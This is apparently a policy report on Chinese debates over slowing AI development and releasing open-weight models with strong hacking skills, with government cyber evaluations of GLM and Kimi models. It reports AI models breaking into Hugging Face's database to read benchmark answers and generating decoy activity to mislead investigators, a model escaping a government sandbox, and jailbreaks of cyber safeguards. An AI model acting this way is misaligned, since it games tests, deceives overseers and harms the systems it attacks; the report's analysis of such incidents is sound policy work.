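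Gao's rule works only if someone can identify the dangerous systems in time. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar who moderated the discussion, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one will cross the limits they have set. A regulator might then not discover that a model could rewrite its goals until it had done so. A general slowdown avoids this problem because it applies to every frontier model, but it also delays the harmless ones. Xue didn't make this argument for a slowdown. DonanımHaber's Turkish article *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that he thinks RSI has already begun but doesn't see a slowdown as the answer.

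Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI development. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents.

The comparison with aviation supports more restraint than Gong seems to want. Regulators must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, and in 2019 they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide after two crashes. An AI regulator with similar powers could hold back a model until its developer showed it was safe. Relying on market forces also seems odd, because companies often say that competition stops them from slowing down. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost".

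Kanchwala and Faisal both rely on the South China Morning Post for what the panelists said. Legal Daily's *2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (2026), which reprints a People's Daily report, quotes opening speeches about cooperation and education. Neither it nor Xinhua's report mentions Gao or the argument over slowing down. People in China who relied on those two reports would not have known about the dispute.

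### The foreign ministry and state media

On September 14, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. He was criticizing how Americans talk about AI and didn't address whether development should slow down. The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War script". It and China Daily, another state newspaper, argued that Amodei wanted to hold Chinese companies back and then use the American lead to build a global safety regime without China.

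*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times report, attributes similar arguments to "Chinese experts". It quotes three, none of whom is an AI researcher. Ma Jihua specializes in the telecom industry, and Li Yong and Zhou Mi work at trade research organizations.

Sheehan and Zhuang find that the official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China. The calls for a slowdown in June and July prompted no official Chinese statements, which supports their reading, although the September essay also attracted more attention in general.

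The American government was no keener on a slowdown than China's, and neither agreed to one. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that before meeting Xi Jinping that month, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China felt the same.

### Skepticism or rejection?

Sheehan and Zhuang argue that much of China's technology and policy community is skeptical of pacing but hasn't rejected it. Skeptics doubt that the proposer is sincere or that the plan would work, but they might accept a proposal with better terms or a reliable way to check compliance, whereas someone who rejected pacing on geopolitical grounds would refuse any American proposal, however fair. If Sheehan and Zhuang are right, foreign governments still have something to negotiate about.

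Sheehan and Zhuang draw on official statements, state media editorials, China's technology and business press, and private conversations. Much of the press coverage simply reported what American executives had said and described the different camps. In the private conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about risks from frontier AI and interest in pacing as one response. Sheehan and Zhuang add that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing".

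The private remarks matter because people in China have reasons not to contradict the foreign ministry in public. But Sheehan and Zhuang don't say how many people expressed this interest, and members of a policy community may not be researchers. People who talk to a foreign think tank may also be unusually open to cooperation, or may emphasize views they share with their visitors.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, similarly told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people might assume. He spoke the week China published the third version of its safety framework, which warns about AI agents and self-improvement. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the newspaper that China was certainly not open to a slowdown on American companies' terms. These views are compatible, since the Chinese government could share Amodei's concerns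 and still reject his proposed remedy.

### Distrust of motives

Ma Jihua argues that leading companies want everyone else to slow down because staying ahead is getting harder. He predicts that no company will slow down. Li Yong thinks that talk of runaway AI gives American companies a face-saving excuse, since their huge investments haven't given them an overwhelming advantage.

This distrust is older than Amodei's essay. After he commented on DeepSeek, Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* described the reaction in WeChat groups that include leading AI engineers in China. Many thought he was not entirely wrong but had conveniently left out important facts. One engineer said that the heads of several American AI companies were calling for restrictions on China's industry.

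Amodei's company, Anthropic, has given researchers in China reason to suspect its motives. *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up, and Anthropic openly says it wants American companies to stay ahead.

But Amodei can want an American lead and also sincerely fear losing control of AI. According to Faisal, Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to better protect its model weights, clean up some of its training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. If this is accurate, Ma's prediction was wrong, though the delay is short and the account is Anthropic's own.

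Amodei's motives also don't affect whether self-improving AI is dangerous. They are a good reason for people in China to oppose his chip controls and to examine closely any plan he designed, but a much weaker reason to oppose a joint slowdown without the controls.

### Is a pause unfair to those who are behind?

Zhang Xuanming complains that a pause favors whoever is already ahead. To test this, suppose an American laboratory leads a Chinese one by six months, each makes one month of progress per month, and a pause lasts twelve months. The table shows each laboratory's progress in months, counting from where the Chinese laboratory starts.

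| Who pauses | American laboratory after a year | Chinese laboratory after a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18 | 12 | American lead of 6 |
| Both | 6 | 0 | American lead of 6 |
| Only the American one | 6 | 12 | Chinese lead of 6 |
| Only the Chinese one | 18 | 0 | American lead of 18 |

In general, the new lead is the old lead, plus the follower's months of pause, minus the leader's.

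Amodei worries about the third row. With a six-month lead, the American laboratory can pause alone for six months before its rival catches up, so a longer pause requires a longer lead. He wants chip controls and action against distillation to help provide that lead by moving China toward the fourth row. In effect, his plan would force China to slow down so that American companies could safely do the same, and engineers in China understandably dislike it.

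A joint pause, by contrast, keeps the American lead at six months, the same as if nobody paused and both laboratories progressed at the same rate. It hurts the Chinese laboratory only if that laboratory was catching up. If it would otherwise have made 15 months of progress in the year, it would have cut the gap to three months, and the pause prevents that gain. If a shortage of chips would have held it to nine months of progress, the gap would have grown to nine months, so a joint pause would help it.

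Estimates of the real gap between Chinese and American AI have been fairly stable. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* says Chinese developers have been around six months behind for some time, and predicts that the gap will widen after new American restrictions. China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power through remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips.

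Some people in China expect to close the gap anyway. In June, Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, and Tang Jie of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long". Someone as confident as Tang will see a joint pause as giving up just before China catches up. But if the new chip controls work as Hindustan Times expects, a joint pause could be one of the better outcomes for China, as long as American companies don't spend it stockpiling chips that China can't buy.

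Zhang's point about resources holds even if the gap doesn't change. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money. A year without a new model could ruin one of them while leaving a richer rival intact. Small American companies face the same risk, so this is partly a conflict between rich developers, including Zhang's employer, Alibaba, and poor ones.

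The table also relies on the doubtful assumption that a laboratory in China would keep its speed if its American rivals stopped. ChinaTalk compares developers in China to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they learn from American models and methods. Without this help, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If the Chinese laboratory progressed at half speed once it had nobody to follow, it would be level with its American rivals after they had paused for twelve months. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power or automated research would probably shrink their lead but not eliminate it. Having them wait longer before releasing finished models might even widen the lead, but this wouldn't be pacing, because their AI capabilities would keep growing in private.

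The main reply to the charge of unfairness is that a joint pause would make both countries safer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that continuing at full speed carries a 5 percent risk of an AI disaster that would harm both countries, and that a year of safety work would cut the risk to 3 percent. The country behind would gain as much protection as the country ahead, so a joint pause could be worth accepting even if it preserved the American lead.

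This reply depends on laboratories using the year for safety work and sharing the results, and on the danger being near enough for a year to matter. Kyle Chan asks why Chinese companies would agree to slow down if they think no crisis is imminent, and says they are trying to speed up. Someone who thinks a takeoff is far away would see immediate drawbacks to a pause and mostly hypothetical benefits.

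### Could anyone make a pause work?

Even people who want a pause may not trust others to observe it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a common view of the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started RSI, but each company or country does better by starting, whatever the others do. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer, gave a similar reason for continuing his work.

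Conitzer notes that some people dispute this framing, and whether it is right affects what kind of agreement could work. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to cheat even if it is certain that the other will comply, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties. But if each side thinks its own RSI could end in disaster, it might prefer to hold off as long as the other does too. An agreement would then mainly need reliable information, because neither side would gain by cheating if the other complied.

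That information would be hard to get, because inspectors could count the chips in a data center more easily than they could tell whether AI agents there were designing the next model or writing office software. The two governments would also have to agree on what to slow. A limit on computing power, a ban on automating AI research and a delay before release are different policies, and a developer could comply with one while ignoring the others.

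Another problem with a conditional American slowdown is that nobody has defined the condition. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and none had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent excuse for not regulating the speed of AI development. Without a defined condition, researchers in China also have little reason to accept restrictions now in return for American restraint later.

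Washington and Beijing have announced arrangements that are much weaker than a pause. After the September summit, the American side announced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither has any means of enforcement or verification. It compares them to the voluntary measures that the United States and the Soviet Union used to reduce the risk of accidental conflict.

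The panelists in Hong Kong were more interested in this kind of cooperation than in a slowdown. Gong wants the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report to each other. There has been little visible progress since the summit. In its announcement, the US promised another exchange by November, but according to Kanchwala, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng don't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject at that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

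## How do researchers in China weigh open release against cyber misuse?

A slowdown would mostly affect future models, but developers in China also have to decide whether to publish the ones they have already built. Most of those who argue publicly for open release work for companies that practice it. They say cybersecurity defenders need models they can inspect, alter and run on their own machines, but attackers can do all of that too.

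Only some of the arguments for openness are about safety. Others are about money, scarce chips or dependence on the United States, and could be correct even if open release doesn't make anyone's computers more secure.

### Inspection by outsiders

The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect and modify them. This is a safety argument, because anyone with the weights can test a model thousands of times without the developer's permission, study its internal activity and check whether the published scores are accurate. They can also measure how much fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, which users of a closed model usually can't do.

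Comparing open-weight models to open-source software is misleading because nobody can read hundreds of billions of weights and see what a model will do, the way a reviewer can read a program and spot a bad line. Inspecting a model therefore mostly means testing it, and most outsiders can start only after the release. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model got around a British government sandbox in August, too late for the result to affect the release.

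Inspecting a model would prevent more harm if it happened before publication. Inspection doesn't require publication, since the developer can first give a few testers access to the model.

### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

The best evidence that defenders need open models comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's production database and read the answers to ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks.

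Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account of the attack. The agents uploaded a dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data processing, which let them run commands on one of its servers. They then took wider control of the machine, collected credentials and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion.

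Investigators had to review more than 17,000 recorded actions, and TechNode (2026) notes that the attackers had generated decoy activity to confuse them. The investigators first sent the records to commercial American models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The provider's safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face said such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

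Hugging Face's team switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, identify which credentials the attackers had accessed and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says its AI-driven analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis didn't send any stolen credentials outside the company.

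At that point Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it. On July 21, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, more capable model. An American company had therefore used a Chinese open model to investigate an attack by closed American models.

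The case shows that a defender may need a model without a provider's restrictions, but it is weaker evidence that everyone should have one. The American models failed because their safeguards blocked the work, so their provider could have solved the problem by loosening them for security teams it had already vetted. Hugging Face wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But a vetted account would still have required sending the stolen credentials to another company, and a team would not want to apply for one during an attack. Hugging Face advises others to have a suitable model ready on their own machines. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) likewise advises investigators to plan for refusals.

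Everything we know about GLM-5.2's performance comes from Hugging Face, which didn't report how many mistakes the model made or whether another open model would have done as well. OpenAI (2026) brought in outside reviewers, but they examined what OpenAI's own models had done, not GLM-5.2's performance. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest, because its business depends on open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, concluded from the same incident that American models should have fewer limits, which would help defenders without requiring anyone to publish weights.

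Few victims of cyberattacks have as much hardware as Hugging Face, and GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights. However, *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the security company noze, mentions software that can run GLM-5.2 slowly in about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the model from disk. That would help a small company investigate an attack, but also a small criminal group that can't afford a cluster.

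### Scarce chips

Another argument for openness is that it saves computing power, which matters more to developers who are short of chips. When one laboratory publishes a model, others can build on it without repeating the part of training that uses the most computing power. Meinhardt and colleagues find that a wide range of Chinese developers prioritize efficient models that others can easily adapt. This argument is mainly economic, but openness also helps safety research, because a university group that could never afford to train a frontier model can still study how a published one fails.

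GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, shows how much a developer can improve an existing model. It has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all its gains to post-training (training done after the main training run). Its score was more than double that of GLM-5.2 on one test of building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Since the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, another group with enough computing power and expertise could have attempted something similar, including a group that wanted a better hacking tool. A laboratory that tests a model only as released may therefore underestimate what others could do with it.

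Most people who adapt these models seem to have more modest aims. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 lists three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized ones, which use less precise numbers to save memory. The count covers only versions published there, so it can't show what attackers do in private.

A shortage of computing power may also make releases less safe. Several people in China's AI industry told Graylin, a technology analyst who visited Shanghai in July 2026, that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). They meant this as a complaint about American chip controls, but if they are right, it is also a reason to worry about the weights those laboratories publish.

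### Independence from foreign suppliers

In June 2026 the American government allowed only its citizens to use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day later (*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, 2026). Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie announced the model on X and said that frontier intelligence "belongs to everyone".

AI News' *GLM 5.2 Is Out* (2026) reproduces Z.ai's announcement of the model in Chinese and English. In it, Z.ai regretted that access to some frontier models had ended abruptly "for non-technical reasons", and argued that science should be global and that the path to AGI "must never be enclosed by high walls". The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) interprets this as marketing to customers who feared losing an American service, since nobody could take an open model away from them. Z.ai hadn't yet put the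 weights online when it made the announcement.

The argument is political and commercial, and it is correct as far as it goes, because no government can revoke a model that a company has saved on its own servers. But Z.ai's phrase "non-technical reasons" leaves out why Washington acted. Forlini reports that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. An open-weight model's safeguards are even easier to defeat, and a government can't take GLM-5.2 away from a criminal who has saved a copy any more than it can from a hospital.

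This argument matters less to users in China, who could get the same independence from a closed Chinese model. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. His warning supports strengthening Chinese defenses, which Beijing could do by giving a model only to Chinese defenders.

### Adoption and reputation

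The laboratory executives Graylin met in Shanghai described openness as more a commercial choice than a political one. They said the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, and that Alibaba kept some of its own closed for business reasons. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so laboratories increasingly rely on revenue from abroad, where people who discover a company through a free download may later pay for its hosted service. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt whether these strategies will remain viable. Graylin doesn't name the executives, and researchers at their laboratories may care about openness for other reasons, as Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek does.

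The Chinese government also benefits from open release. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy and contributed to the same collection, argues that Beijing wants to export AI as an affordable and reliable supplier, and that openness is central to Xi Jinping's strategy. Neither she nor the laboratory leaders claim that popularity makes a model safe. If attackers misuse a popular model, the developer keeps the customers and reputation it has gained, while the victims suffer most of the harm.

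### Z.ai's case for GLM-5.3

Z.ai has made the most detailed Chinese argument that a model with strong hacking skills should be open. When it announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled conditions. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws at their maintainers' request, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

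Z.ai argued on X that a world with "open attack surfaces" must "also have an open shield". The code of open-source software is public, so anyone can search it for weaknesses. Z.ai thinks defenders should have an equally available tool for finding them first. Tang described the model as "ready for cyber defense" in a post that KrASIA quotes.

KrASIA also reports that Z.ai acknowledges GLM-5.3 is better at finding and confirming flaws than at exploiting them or carrying out complete operations. If that gap is large, the model may help defenders more than attackers, since a defender often only needs to find and fix the flaw. But an attacker can find a flaw with GLM-5.3 and then write the exploit by hand or with another model. The gap is also shrinking. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card (2026), the description accompanying the download, states that the largest gains in cyber capability came in the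 later stages of exploitation.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that the model's skill at building exploits then rose further than the company had intended. Z.ai calls these abilities "emergent", a less precise description that could suggest they appeared by accident. On the model card, it concedes that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". A developer that can't predict how well its next model will hack has good reason to test it before publishing, and some reason to doubt that two weeks is enough.

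Z.ai has since released the weights, and Hugging Face counts about 410,000 downloads in a month, though one user may account for many of them. The model card contains benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, but no results from the safety tests that justified the delay. Readers of the card therefore can't tell whether the tests found anything or whether Z.ai changed the model as a result.

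### Has anyone checked the 2,436 flaws?

Z.ai's main evidence is a public register of flaws. The register listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, when noze examined it on August 18. Z.ai had disclosed the details of 53, about 2 percent, and kept the rest under embargo. Embargoes are normal because publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it would help attackers, but they also prevent outsiders from checking the total.

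The register credits the findings to several organizations:

| Submitted by | Findings | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clouditera Security | 1,364 | 56 |
| A Tsinghua University laboratory | 325 | 13 |
| A Nankai University laboratory | 212 | 9 |
| NSFOCUS, a security company | 205 | 8 |
| Others | 330 | 14 |

baeke.info (2026) reports Z.ai's explanation that it worked with Chinese security teams and that the total is what remained after expert review. So people have checked the findings, but apparently the same partners who helped to produce them. There doesn't seem to be any independent audit of the whole list. Noze considers the total the output of a disclosure program rather than of a model, which seems right, since the register doesn't show how much of the work the experts did.

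Expert review matters because AI tools produce many false alarms. In a separate CyberGym exercise, AI agents caused 759 crashes in software that already had its latest relevant fixes. Those crashes revealed only nine distinct, previously unknown flaws, or one for every 84 crashes. At that rate, 2,436 unreviewed crashes would reveal only 29 real flaws. Z.ai's 2,436 findings almost certainly include more, because Z.ai says experts have already removed the false alarms.

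Sources also disagree on how severe the flaws are. Axios and noze describe more than 1,000 of them as critical or high in severity, while baeke.info describes the same 1,097 as "medium-to-high". The site also reports that the flaws had gone undiscovered for 26.6 years on average. That would date the average flaw to around 2000, before many of today's widely used open-source projects existed, so the figure may cover only some of the findings.

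Even if every finding is real, the list supports giving GLM models to defenders more than it supports publishing GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai and its partners compiled it before those weights were public, although some may have used GLM-5.2, which was already open. The timing is also a problem, because on August 18 maintainers had about ten days until the planned release and most of the findings were still under embargo. Some findings may already have had fixes, but anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could start looking for the rest.

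### The case against open release

Few people at Chinese laboratories argue publicly against open release, and named model developers who do are hard to find. One reason may be that their employers publish open models and the country's leader has praised openness. Graylin found that most laboratories treat safety as a matter of obeying regulations and that regulators are mainly concerned with controlling information, which may be another reason.

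Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai give the clearest Chinese statement of the risks of open release. Their framework explains how fine-tuning removes safeguards and why a developer can't take a release back. A March 2026 report from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns more generally that terrorists and criminal groups could misuse frontier AI. Its contributors are policy scholars, and someone could accept their warning without wanting to restrict open weights.

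Open and closed models differ most clearly in monitoring. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (2026), Joshua Saxe, who isn't writing from China, explains that attackers who used closed frontier models had to set up fake accounts and coax the models into helping. The provider also logged their use, so a later investigation could expose their methods and targets. An attacker who runs GLM-5.2 privately doesn't face this risk.

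Monitoring didn't protect Hugging Face from OpenAI's own models, and defenders of openness can fairly use this to question how well companies supervise their systems. But someone can at least examine OpenAI's records to find out what happened, whereas nobody keeps such records for a stranger's private copy of a model.

The concern about slow patching is harder to answer. After a model finds a flaw, a maintainer has to confirm it and write a fix, and then every organization that uses the software has to install it. Suppose a bank installs the fix 2 days after it is published, and a small clinic with no security staff installs it after 60. The clinic is exposed for 58 days longer, and the published fix may show attackers where the flaw was. Z.ai's scans could help the maintainer find the flaw sooner, but they wouldn't help the clinic install the fix.

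More powerful tools could slow the maintainer down. Noze warns that a model that produces more suspected flaws moves the bottleneck to the people who have to verify them. Attackers lose little by being wrong often, because they need only one flaw that works. But they still need skill. A researcher told Axios, in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), that much of the AI-made malware seen so far wasn't very good, and that attackers' ability to use AI lagged behind their ambitions.

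### Staged release and the replies to it

A developer can give a model to trusted defenders before releasing it openly. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that Z.ai was, to the best of his knowledge, the first Chinese laboratory to publicly justify delaying an open release on safety grounds, which it did with GLM-5.3 (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026). Concordia AI wrote its open-weight framework with Z.ai, so Wagner has ties to the developer. Still, the delay is evidence that at least one Chinese developer accepts that a model can be too capable to release openly as soon as it is ready.

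The government may become more involved. On ChinaTalk, the analysts Kevin Xu and Matt Sheehan discussed why a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos would probably go first to ministries and large state-owned companies. The closest American precedent is Glasswing, Anthropic's program that gives selected organizations early access to Mythos.

Supporters of openness have two main replies to restrictions like these. One comes from Delangue, who says attackers already use AI agents and ignore guardrails, so withholding open models mainly handicaps defenders. This argument about marginal risk holds only if attackers already have something about as good as the withheld model. It is therefore more convincing for a model that matches existing open ones than for one that is clearly better at hacking.

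His other reply is that open models give defensive tools to everyone, "not just the biggest companies". This is a stronger objection, because developers tend to choose organizations they already know for trusted-access programs. Tang's worry about losing access also applies, since a developer can remove a partner it has admitted. But early access for a few doesn't have to exclude everyone else for long, and Z.ai's offer to scan projects would let maintainers benefit without qualifying as security partners.

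Deciding how long the early stage should last is harder. Two weeks has no obvious connection to how quickly people can fix the flaws a model finds. Z.ai could instead wait until maintainers had dealt with the most serious findings on its register, which would make its "open shield" argument more convincing. But slow maintainers, or a rival that wanted to obstruct a release, could then delay it. Tang has said that Z.ai will probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable by the end of 2026, so the company may soon face this decision again.

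## How much do openly released Chinese models add to cyber risk?

The British and American governments have both tested Chinese open-weight models on hacking tasks. They estimate that the best ones are roughly four to seven months behind American companies' closed models, a smaller gap than in 2025. The tests measure what a model can do in a simulation. They don't show how many real break-ins a release causes or prevents, so they can't settle Z.ai's claim that open models help defenders as well as attackers.

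### How far behind are they?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each, AISI looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

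One set of tests has 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical job who knows little about security, and the hardest 8 usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

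The other tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out an entire attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the strongest hacking models of its time. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this range, so the headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

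AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. Also, when a model stalls halfway, the testers can't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached nearly the same answer. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability on par with that of Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of four months. CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. On its scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that had solved a task half the time would then solve it about 91 percent of the time.

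AISI's similar result on different tasks makes it less likely that CAISI made Chinese models look weaker than they are here. Such bias would otherwise be a concern, because CAISI is supposed to promote American leadership in AI as well as measure it. When it evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced the results with the words "American AI dominates".

The gap seems to have narrowed. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. That autumn, CAISI found that the best American model it tested solved over 20 percent more cyber tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, and it later judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be only a modest improvement on V3.1. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months, but it relied on external data, so its estimate isn't directly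 comparable with the newer figure of 6 to 10 months.

Security companies' tests made GLM-5.2 look stronger. In June, Axios described its ability to work as an agent as rivalling that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at about half the cost, and pointed to evaluations by two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep. The headline of SecureWorld's *Alert*, an article in the security trade press, claims that GLM-5.2 "just matched Mythos on bug-finding". CAISI's results look very different:

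| Model | ExploitBench score (%) | CTF-Archive puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38 | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 71 |
| Mythos Preview | 57 | 66 |

The two accounts can both be right because they concern different skills. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the fix, and scores how powerful an exploit the model can build. A model may be very good at spotting faulty code and still be poor at turning it into a working attack. An attacker usually needs both skills, so the bug-finding headline overstates how close GLM-5.2 was to Mythos.

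### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before its weights became public. They found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32 in "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21 percent two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points between models may not mean much.

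The most serious result in ExploitBench is an exploit that lets an attacker run any program on the target's machine. K3, the open model, achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models did so for 20 on average.

However, K3 completed all of "The Last Ones" in one of its ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. One success in ten runs is thin evidence of its true success rate, which by a standard statistical calculation could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the rate were 10 percent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That figure assumes nobody notices the failures, as in "The Last Ones", which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A well-run company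 might block the attacker after the first attempt.

The assessment is preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the two institutes could run only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was a larger step. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported their tests of it at Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12 percent), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14 percent). Even if the attempts were independent, a gap that small could easily be chance. They aren't fully independent, because the benchmark has only 41 flaws and the models tried the same ones repeatedly.

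On a second benchmark, which Anthropic built for its own use, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. Four is a small number, but this result is among the most useful for judging what GLM-5.3 added, because it compares the model with GLM-5.2, which attackers could already download.

Anthropic also had security researchers work alongside the models. In one trial, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash produced a working exploit from two publicly known flaws. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of a person's time, and cost $20.40. The people in these trials knew what to ask for and could recognize a promising result, so the cost to an amateur might be much higher.

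Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* says Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly asked the US government to consider restricting open releases tied to unauthorized distillation. But anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the ExploitBench test, so Anthropic would risk being caught if it exaggerated that result. Its figures for Mythos Preview and its private benchmark are harder for outsiders to check.

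CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic's comparison fits this estimate, because Mythos Preview came out in April and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August.

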